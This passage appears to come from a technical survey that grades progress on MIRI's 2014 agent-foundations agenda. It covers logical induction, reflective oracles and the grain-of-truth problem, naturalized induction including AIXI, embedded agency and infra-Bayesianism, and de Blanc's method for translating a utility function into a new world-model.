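A more basic problem is that the theorems don't guarantee anything about a particular day. Setting all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23 leaves it a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. There is also no computable rule for how long to wait before a theorem's price must be close to $1. Suppose a rule gave such a day for any sentence and any margin, so that if the sentence were a theorem, its price would stay within that margin of $1 after that day. One could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence were a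 theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If not, its price would settle below $1, so for some small enough margin it would be outside the margin after the given day. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of PA, so the rule can't exist.

Logical inductors also fail the Gaifman condition, as must any computable method with these other properties. For example, a logical inductor over PA becomes nearly certain by day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. But the probability it gives to "PA is consistent" never approaches 1. PA can't prove this sentence, by Gödel's theorem, and the inductor keeps some probability on completions of PA in which the sentence is false. In those completions, a "non-standard" number, larger than every ordinary number, encodes a supposed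 proof of a contradiction.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the sentences are meant to describe. If they are only about what follows from PA's axioms, it is right to stay unsure, but someone who means the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on will want the Gaifman condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that, given the other axioms set out by Gaifman and Marc Snir, interpreting the sentences as being about the ordinary numbers implies the Gaifman condition. No probability function that meets all the axioms can be defined in the language of arithmetic, and being definable is a much weaker requirement than being computable. Getting a computable function therefore requires dropping the assumption that the sentences are about the ordinary numbers.

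### Successors and rivals

One line of work returned to ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner starts with a prior and revises it after each proof. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes an obstacle to this approach. For a broad class of reasoners, someone who picks which true implications to reveal can push the probability of a sentence up or down as far as they like. This works because learning that A implies B tends to lower belief in A and raise belief in B. For example, some people trust the axiom of choice less once they learn it implies that one can cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the same size (the Banach–Tarski paradox).

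*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that doesn't have this weakness. It assigns every sentence a positive probability of selection and draws sentences one at a time, rejecting any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat treats this sequence as the order in which the reasoner is shown sentences. As long as a sentence doesn't contradict the earlier ones, its probability of coming next is at least its original probability of selection, so no choice of evidence can push its probability below that. The updated probabilities also converge to a coherent distribution. This method is simpler than a market of traders, but these two guarantees don't include recognizing patterns early, such as assigning 10% probability to each possible value of a late digit of π.

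Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) applies a similar betting argument to predicting sequences of observations. A hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it can specify that every second digit is 0 and leave the other digits open. If the true source fits one of the hypotheses on the list, the forecasts converge to fit that hypothesis too. This weakens the realizability assumption, since no hypothesis has to describe the source completely.

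Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer studied choices rather than beliefs in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decisions, and for each one, each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. Roughly, the agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. Such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payoff. This partly addresses decision-making, which logical induction leaves out, but it doesn't answer either 2014 entry, because both are about probabilities.

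The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has taken a different approach. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, introduced **heuristic estimators**, which take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. The estimator treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows otherwise. For example, a number near *n* has roughly a 1 in ln *n* chance of being prime, so a first guess is that *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime about once in (ln *n*)² cases. The estimate changes when the estimator is given the argument that *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even. A logical inductor would have to learn such things from a long history of similar questions, whereas a heuristic estimator is meant to give a sensible answer to a single question from the arguments at hand.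 No candidate at the time had all the properties the three researchers wanted, and they left finding one as an open problem.

Logical induction was still a standard reference on the subject as of September 2026. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) presents it to mathematicians as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved, such as whether another program will cooperate.

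### Grades

**Impossible possibilities: solved.** The problem was how limited reasoners can approximate a distribution over complete theories. A logical inductor is computable, and its prices converge to such a distribution. Demski's 2012 method already did that much, so the problem is only interesting if the reasoner must also have sensible beliefs before the proofs arrive. Logical inductors do, in the sense that they eventually learn any pattern an efficient trader could profit from. The main objection is that this could take an absurdly long time, which would matter for a 2016 entry but not for a 2014 one. Garrabrant and colleagues called their work only a "partial solution", but they meant to the whole problem of reasoning about logical facts, including deciding what to think about.

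**Logical priors: partly solved.** Soares and Fallenstein wanted a prior that a bounded reasoner can approximate, and they asked what prior gives a nonzero probability to the set of completions of PA. The second demand is difficult because PA has infinitely many axioms. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be zero. Logical inductors meet both demands. A logical inductor that starts from pure logic gives a positive probability to all the axioms being true, and conditioning it on them produces a logical inductor for PA.

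The remaining requirement is that the prior be "satisfactory", and there is still no agreement on what that means. Listing the traders in a different order can change the final price of a sentence that the axioms don't settle, and the criterion doesn't favour any order. Sawin and Demski's theorem also means that no prior a computer can approximate will be satisfactory to anyone who insists on the Gaifman condition. These problems aren't enough to mark the entry "disputed as ill-posed", because the entry never mentioned that condition, and a good case for some other set of properties could still settle it.

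## Reflective oracles and the grain-of-truth problem

A logical inductor can estimate what a program will output before anyone has run it. This is harder when the program is also trying to predict the predictor. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers a game of matching pennies between two deterministic programs that have unlimited computing power and know each other's code. Each program chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second works out that the first will play heads, it will play tails. But the first can work that out too, and would then play tails itself, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. If each program tries to predict the other's choice by running it, both get stuck in an infinite loop.

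The usual answer in game theory is to let the players randomize. If both choose heads half the time, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a **Nash equilibrium**. But this doesn't explain how the players would come to believe the right things about each other.

### Why priors leave out the other players

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer partly explained how players could reach a Nash equilibrium. They considered players who repeat a known game forever, start with priors over each other's strategies, update by Bayes' rule, and maximize expected reward. If every prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. This probability, which can be tiny, is called a "grain of truth". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known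 Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the **grain-of-truth problem** as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that includes the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that same class.

Small classes of strategies can meet the grain-of-truth requirement. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more in any single round but both players do better if both cooperate. For each round *t*, the class contains the strategy of cooperating until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defecting forever. It also contains the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever. If a player believes the opponent is using one of these strategies, the player's best strategy is also in the class.

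This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. It may then be best to defect first and later offer to cooperate again, in case the opponent is using tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the class does that.

A class of all possible strategies is too large for any prior to give each one a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. The computable strategies are countable, but the best response to a prior over all of them is generally not computable, so it falls outside the class. Solomonoff's learner is likewise not one of the computable rules it learns.

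John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies has all four of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
- For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomizing one gives more than some fixed probability.
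- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can query while they run. A halting oracle determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. It doesn't help with matching pennies, because it can't in general answer questions about programs that use it.

A **reflective oracle** answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle. Each query names a program *M*, which may toss coins, and a threshold *p*. The question is whether *M* outputs 1 with probability above *p*. If *M* is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle *O* must follow two rules, where an answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no:

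$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle can give either answer or pick one at random. It makes a new random choice for each query.

A program *D* can query the oracle about whether *D* itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, then *D* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

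- If *q* is less than ½, then *D* outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must therefore always say yes, which would make *q* equal to 1.
- If *q* is more than ½, then *D* outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must therefore always say no, which would make *q* equal to 0.
- If *q* is exactly ½, then *D* outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer.

Only the last case is consistent, so the oracle has to toss a fair coin. *D* makes any fixed answer false by reversing it, but reversing a fair coin toss gives another fair coin toss. If *D* used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70% of the time.

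If a program might never stop, the oracle behaves as if the probability that it never stops were divided between the outputs 0 and 1 in some consistent way. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists with a fixed-point theorem related to the one used for the logical inductor's prices.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

The same paper describes an agent that makes decisions with a single query. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of its two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *E* be a program that outputs 1 with probability

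$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

The probability that *E* outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, then *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. The agent never runs *E*, so there is no infinite loop even if *E* simulates another agent that is asking the oracle about the first one.

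Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, and the first plays heads more than half the time. Tails is then strictly better for the second, so the oracle must always direct it to tails. That makes tails strictly better for the first, which contradicts the assumption. Similar arguments rule out everything except both players choosing heads exactly half the time. In general, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on their queries. Any Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle.

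This result assumes that the agent is given a program that describes what would happen if it took each action. The 2014 agenda listed finding such a program as an unsolved problem in its entries on counterfactuals.

### A learner as powerful as its world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it can't correctly model a game against another copy of AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls this a fundamental flaw, because real environments contain equally powerful systems. The paper replaces ordinary programs with programs that can toss coins and query a reflective oracle, a solution summarized in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*. The resulting versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI are programs of this kind, so they can consider worlds that contain reasoners like themselves.

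A stronger ordinary deterministic oracle would not have been enough. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for the hypotheses available with such an oracle always needs more power than the oracle provides. A stronger oracle also enlarges the set of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger set needs more power than the stronger oracle provides.

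### The solution and its repair

Leike and colleagues used this to solve the grain-of-truth problem. They fixed a reflective oracle and took the class of all strategies that a program can compute with it. This class includes every computable strategy, as well as best responses for players with a wide range of priors over the class, including priors that favour short programs. A program can estimate the values of two actions to any precision but might never determine whether they are exactly tied. The oracle settles this because it can give either answer in a tie.

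Nachbar's theorem still holds, but this class lacks the third property on his list. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, on turn *t*, queries the oracle about program number *t* in a list of all programs and makes the move the program is less likely to make. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each makes a different move from this strategy on at least one turn.

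Wyeth and colleagues also discuss a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who added small random amounts to the players' rewards. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward, and the random amounts almost always break this tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. The oracle can also restore the tie, because its answers determine how programs that never stop are treated, and each player's beliefs give these programs some weight. This works mathematically, but it is an odd explanation for why the players randomize.

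A grain of truth isn't enough to ensure that players reach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time, and could win every time by playing tails, tails, heads. But if each player's prior makes it very likely that any departure from their current habit leads to zero reward forever, neither ever finds it worth checking, and they never reach an equilibrium.

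Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues showed that if all the players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is within any fixed margin of a best response approaches 1.

Kalai and Lehrer's problem was slightly different, since it concerned players who simply maximize expected reward in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to that version, and they provide one. In any computable repeated game where the players see each other's moves, purely Bayesian players with suitable priors over the class will almost surely come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to explore deliberately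 or know that the others are Bayesian.

### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum found that the reflective learner also has an advantage when there are no other players. In some strings of digits, every even-numbered digit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered digits follow no computable rule. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the repetition. They used the learner's own forecasts to choose odd-numbered digits that kept misleading it about the even-numbered ones. A normalized version, whose probabilities always add up to 1, does learn such patterns.

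Kusum's proof for the reflective learner uses a forecaster that applies the repetition rule to the even digits and copies the learner's own forecasts for the odd ones. Because the learner belongs to its own class of hypotheses, this forecaster does too. As in ordinary Solomonoff induction, the learner's total loss can therefore exceed the forecaster's by only a fixed amount. The two have the same loss on the odd digits and the forecaster has none on the even digits, so the learner's total loss on the even digits is finite, and the probability it assigns to the correct even digit must approach 1.

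The theorem also covers rules that only limit the probability of the next digit to a range, such as 0.6 to 0.7. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the learner's forecast and the permitted range at step *t*. For any source that obeys the rule,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \;\leq\; (K + C)\ln 2$$

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If *K* + *C* were 100, the learner could expect to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,470 times, however long the string.

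Kosoy's 2017 method for incomplete hypotheses covers a broader range of hypotheses but needs a specially built forecaster. Kusum's guarantees apply to the reflective version of Solomonoff's learner and include calibration on every sequence. Logical inductors have a weaker guarantee when frequencies never settle, but their task is harder because they may have to assign probabilities to new sentences before learning whether earlier ones were true. It is still unknown whether the normalized, non-reflective version of Solomonoff induction can learn partial rules that involve chance.

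### How much depends on the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers outright, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is **limit computable**, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. At stage *k*, the program considers the first *k* queries, rounds its answers to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the queried programs for *k* steps to look for violations of the rules. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries other answers. There is no general way to tell how close the guesses are. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result from binary outputs to any finite set of outputs, but the method is still far from practical.

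The need for exploration is also a limitation. Thompson sampling sometimes tests hypotheses that a cautious player would not test, which could be disastrous if a single mistake is irreversible. It also doesn't teach players how to respond in situations that never come up, so the equilibrium they reach may depend on bad predictions about what would happen if someone deviated.

There are many reflective oracles, and the choice between them can determine what the players do. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Some reflective oracles lead to the first and others to the second, so the theory doesn't determine which will happen. The convergence theorems also assume that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this critical and find it hard to justify for people. They think it makes more sense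 for an agent predicting its own behaviour, and perhaps for the parts of a single mind.

### Credit for an unlisted problem

Hutter listed the grain-of-truth problem as an open question in 2009. It isn't on either of MIRI's lists, but the work on reflective oracles connects it to the 2014 agenda's entry on naturalized induction, which is about learning about a world that contains the learner. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano cite the 2014 agenda when they discuss how to treat agents as an ordinary part of their environment. The paper on reflective AIXI, by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, cites MIRI's report on realistic world-models. Soares and Fallenstein refer readers to the same report for the details of naturalized induction.

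The solution therefore gets no separate grade, although it answers a question open in game theory since 1993. It counts as partial progress on naturalized induction because it provides a class of possible worlds that can include reasoners as powerful as the learner. But reflective AIXI is still separate from its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further, using a related kind of oracle that lets an agent consider whole universes containing agents that use the same method of prediction.

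## Naturalized induction: learning about a world that contains the learner

Solomonoff induction describes a learner that watches a world from outside. The 2014 entry on naturalized induction is about a learner that is inside the world and runs on it. Soares and Fallenstein put four questions in the entry:

1. What, formally, is the learning problem that such an agent faces?
2. Which environments embed the agent?
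3. What is a simplicity prior over those environments (one that gives simpler ones more weight)?
4. How should one score the agent?

Solomonoff's version has an answer to each, with any program that prints digits counting as an environment. If *S*(*A*, *M*) is the total of the logarithms of the probabilities that agent *A* gave to the digits that program *M* printed, the agent's overall score is

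$$\sum_M 2^{-\text{length}(M)} \, S(A, M)$$

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) looked for a similar formula for an embedded agent but did not find one. Almost no programs contain any particular agent, and nobody had a good definition of "contain". The set of environments also has to include the real world, whose physics may differ from what we think. It is also unclear whether an agent should score better for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings duller and so easier to predict. Soares expected any answers to be uncomputable.

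### Why AIXI is not the answer

Suppose a robot runs AIXI on a computer in its chest and is about to drop an anvil on itself. AIXI's hypotheses describe only its inputs and outputs. Some predict that the rewards will stop after the anvil lands, but none can express that this is because the anvil will destroy the computer that chooses the actions. AIXI plans as if it will still be picking the best action on every later turn.

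*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) called this "immortalism". A commenter replied that AIXI could run on several machines in different places, learn that whenever one breaks it can no longer see or act there, and correctly infer what would happen if they all broke. This is a fair reply about death, but the commenter left open whether AIXI would handle other changes to itself, such as cut communication cables.

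Soares gives an example of a problem that AIXI can't learn to solve from experience. A box holds ten prizes. One action takes a single prize, and another cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to crack it takes a very heavy computation. If the box's thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. AIXI's hypotheses take only its actions as input, and the same action could come from a cool computer or a hot one, so no hypothesis of this kind can describe the game.

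Restricting AIXI to hypotheses that a real computer could run makes the problem worse. Suppose a learner considers only programs that take at most a million steps per turn. Running them all takes more than a million steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains the learner does too. The learner therefore gives zero probability to every world it could be in.

### Agents that the world computes

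*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already proposed a score for embedded agents. In the first version of the score, the world stores the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both, but an outside device runs the code. On each turn, the agent proposes its next program, and the world returns the program the agent actually gets.

In the second version, the world runs the code too. The agent is then just a region of the world, and its designers choose only the region's initial contents, $\pi_1$, up to a maximum length. The best choice is the one with the highest value *V*, where

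$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \big[\gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the region at step *t*, ρ gives the probability of each next state, *u* rates the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step *t*. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. An agent might be a square of cells containing a pattern called a "heart", and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial design has to detect and avoid them. The formula has no separate actions or observations, and the agent's destruction is one possible next state.

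Soares objected that ρ already has to contain everything one believes about the world, so the formula doesn't help with choosing a prior. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves noted that if the environment can read the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

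### Embedded agency and Cartesian frames

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) greatly broadened this problem. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clear input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

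Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into four areas: making decisions, modelling a world larger than oneself, building trustworthy successors, and preventing one's own parts from working against each other. Naturalized induction mostly belongs to the second. The other areas include counterfactuals, Vingean reflection and corrigibility, which have their own entries on the 2014 list. The article therefore explains what much of the list has in common, but it is an informal survey and doesn't propose a way to score an agent. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, from the same series, an approximate version of AIXI would still solve the wrong problem.

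In 2020 Garrabrant proposed **Cartesian frames**, which describe an agent without assuming a single correct boundary between it and the world. A frame is a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way everything else could be, and each cell is the resulting world. The same world can have many frames, with a person, a hand or a company as the agent.

The table then determines what an agent can control or observe. An agent controls a light if one row has the light on in every column and another has it off in every column. It observes the light if, for any two rows, there is a third whose light-on cells match the first row and whose light-off cells match the second. No agent can both control and observe the light, because the first row could then be one where the light is always off and the second one where it is always on. Any light-on cell in the third row would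 have to match a light-off cell, and any light-off cell would have to match a light-on cell. Cartesian frames are a precise language for boundaries, but they don't include a prior or a method of learning.

### One program for the agent and its world

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to a single string of alternating actions and observations.

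They tested it in a very simple environment, where the reward is always a copy of the last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's forecasts give to the correct rewards approaches zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number. The proof adapts the 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on digits that repeat. If the forecasts are rescaled to always add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. It is unknown whether this also holds for environments that involve chance.

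This is weaker evidence against joint AIXI than it may seem, because an adversary picks the misleading actions and joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter still prefer reflective AIXI, which belongs to the same class of programs as its environments. They think its main limitation is its unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two ideas. A "universe" is a single program that prints both the agent's actions and its observations. A universe whose shortest description is *K* bits long starts with weight $2^{-K}$. The agent doesn't know which program produces its actions, so it is uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings. It predicts with a weighted average over all the universes, including some that contain agents using this same average.

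To make this consistent, the programs can consult an oracle, related to the reflective oracle, that answers questions about the average's forecasts. The paper proves that a suitable oracle exists for every prior of a broad type, and that the agent's forecasts converge to the right probabilities in any universe of this class, including universes that contain close approximations of the agent.

This is probably the most complete formal answer to the entry so far. A universe can stop printing, so the agent can consider histories that end. But the paper sets aside cases where the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy, which were a large part of the original worry.

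The other gap is that the agent can get stuck, like the matching-pennies players who never explore. An embedded agent can even treat a change in its own behavior as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The paper proves that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior makes that policy look best to the agent.

### Learning without the true hypothesis

The oracle constructions keep the realizability assumption and enlarge the set of hypotheses until it holds. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel instead developed **infra-Bayesianism**, which Kosoy describes in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for learners that can't assume realizability.

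In this theory a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent doesn't assign probabilities within the set, and judges each option by the worst distribution in it. For example, suppose a traveller has two hypotheses about the day and wants to arrive on time:

| Option | Chance of arriving on time if the day is normal (60% likely) | Chance if there is a storm (40% likely) | Worst-case value |
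|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 |
| Train | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62 |

An infra-Bayesian traveller takes the train. A Bayesian who used the middle of each range would value driving at 0.66, and would drive.

Hypotheses can be incomplete, as in Kosoy's 2017 forecasting method, so an embedded agent can leave out most of a world that is too large to represent.

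In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small working infra-Bayesian agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records the reward it would have expected under those possibilities. Without this record, its view of the worst case could shift as evidence arrived, and it might abandon a plan it had been right to choose.

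In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes gave −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky. An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not following the best policy for the true world.

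| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

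Caution can also stop the agent from learning. In another test, the first arm's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. As Aryal and colleagues point out, it would choose this arm even if the first had paid more for a long time. This makes sense if an opponent controls the odds, but is wasteful otherwise.

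A separate question is whether a computer can learn this way efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a partial answer. In its setting, each hypothesis only limits the average outcome of each arm, and an adversary can choose any distribution within those limits. The learner is judged against someone who knows the true limits but not the adversary's choices.

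Kosoy and Pathak studied a case where the rewards and the limits are linear. Their simplest learner keeps a region of outcomes that seem possible and plays the arm with the best worst case in that region. If the average of many results falls outside the region, the learner enlarges it. A refined version runs in polynomial time. Its regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average loss per round to about a tenth. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient solution.

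Kosoy and Pathak also say the grain-of-truth problem is still open. They want a "general and natural" class of strategies and count the reflective-oracle results as progress towards one.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel applied these ideas directly to the 2014 entry in a post subtitled "a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction". Each hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, which the agent may not have worked out yet. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a world runs a program if a different output from the program would require a different physical state.

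The agent can look for worlds that run its own source code, so it doesn't need special input and output channels. This directly answers the question of which environments embed an agent. The agent's goals are about which programs run and what they output, and these goals also provide a way to score the agent.

The main objection is that the theory restricts those goals so that running an additional program never makes things worse by the agent's standards. Such an agent couldn't want to prevent a computation, even a detailed simulation of someone suffering. Most people would want a theory of rational agents to allow that preference.

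### Has learning theory already solved this?

Some alignment researchers think learning theory has largely explained how a learner too limited to run Solomonoff induction can still generalize from old data to new. If they're right, this would be important for understanding real AI systems, but it would meet at most part of the third demand, by showing what sort of preference for simplicity a limited learner has. Such results usually treat the source of the data as separate from the learner. They don't determine which worlds contain the learner, or how to score a learner that the world can alter.

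The claim is also too strong for agents that act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists as an open problem how to train neural networks to approximate Bayesian prediction with a simplicity prior. Kosoy and Pathak note that without realizability, learning is often computationally intractable even for prediction tasks that are otherwise easy, and reinforcement learning usually takes an impractical amount of data.

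### Grade

| Demand | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The formal problem | Partly met | *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states a precise problem for an agent inside its universe, but leaves out changes to the agent's policy. |
| The environments that embed the agent | Not met | The same paper includes all computable universes and doesn't pick out those that contain a given agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does, but at the cost of an implausible limit on goals. |
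| A simplicity prior | Met | The weights $2^{-K}$ work for universes that contain the agent. Given a definition of the right subset, one could restrict the prior to it and rescale. |
| A score | Partly met | Orseau and Ring's formula can score histories in which the agent changes or dies, but someone has to supply the probabilities and the utility function. |

Naturalized induction is **partly solved**, because one of the four demands now has a good answer. It doesn't count as "reformulated" because, although Demski and Garrabrant moved to the wider question of embedded agency, Hutter, Kosoy and their co-authors have continued to work on how an agent can learn about a world that contains it.

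## Ontology identification: tying a goal to things in the world

Orseau and Ring's formula needs a utility function over histories of the world, which is hard to supply even for a simple goal. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that should produce as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. AIXI's models of the world are programs, and their parts aren't labeled "carbon atom". A careful search might find the atoms in a program that simulates them, but it's much less clear what to search for in a program that simulates quantum physics, where atoms aren't basic objects.

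An *ontology* is the set of things that a goal or a model refers to. The 2014 entry on **ontology identification** is about how to find a goal's ontology in a given world-model and which types of world-model allow this. The entry on **multi-level world-models** is about how to build suitable models from sense data. Soares and Fallenstein wanted such models for teaching an agent what people value. If people label states of the agent's current model as good or bad, the labels may stop making sense when the model changes. If they label observations instead, such as camera images, the agent has to learn which things in the world the labels are about.

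The 2016 entry on **generalizable environmental goals** is the practical version, for systems that learn their goals from sensor data.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate a utility function when an agent replaces its model. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a model gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and for each state, the chance of each sensor reading. A map *m* then links each new state *s* to a probability distribution over the old states *o*, and the new state gets the average of their utilities:

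$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o m(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To choose *m*, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction and looks for the pair with which each model best reproduces the other's behavior. Translating a state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts. The two models' sensor readings should also match after translation.

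De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each new end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and the other squares get 0. If the agent had wanted to be on the old third square, the new fourth square would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

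De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It needs finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The corridor is also an easy case because the models differ by only one square, while a model built from atoms and one built from quantum fields have much less in common.

### The sandwich in the room

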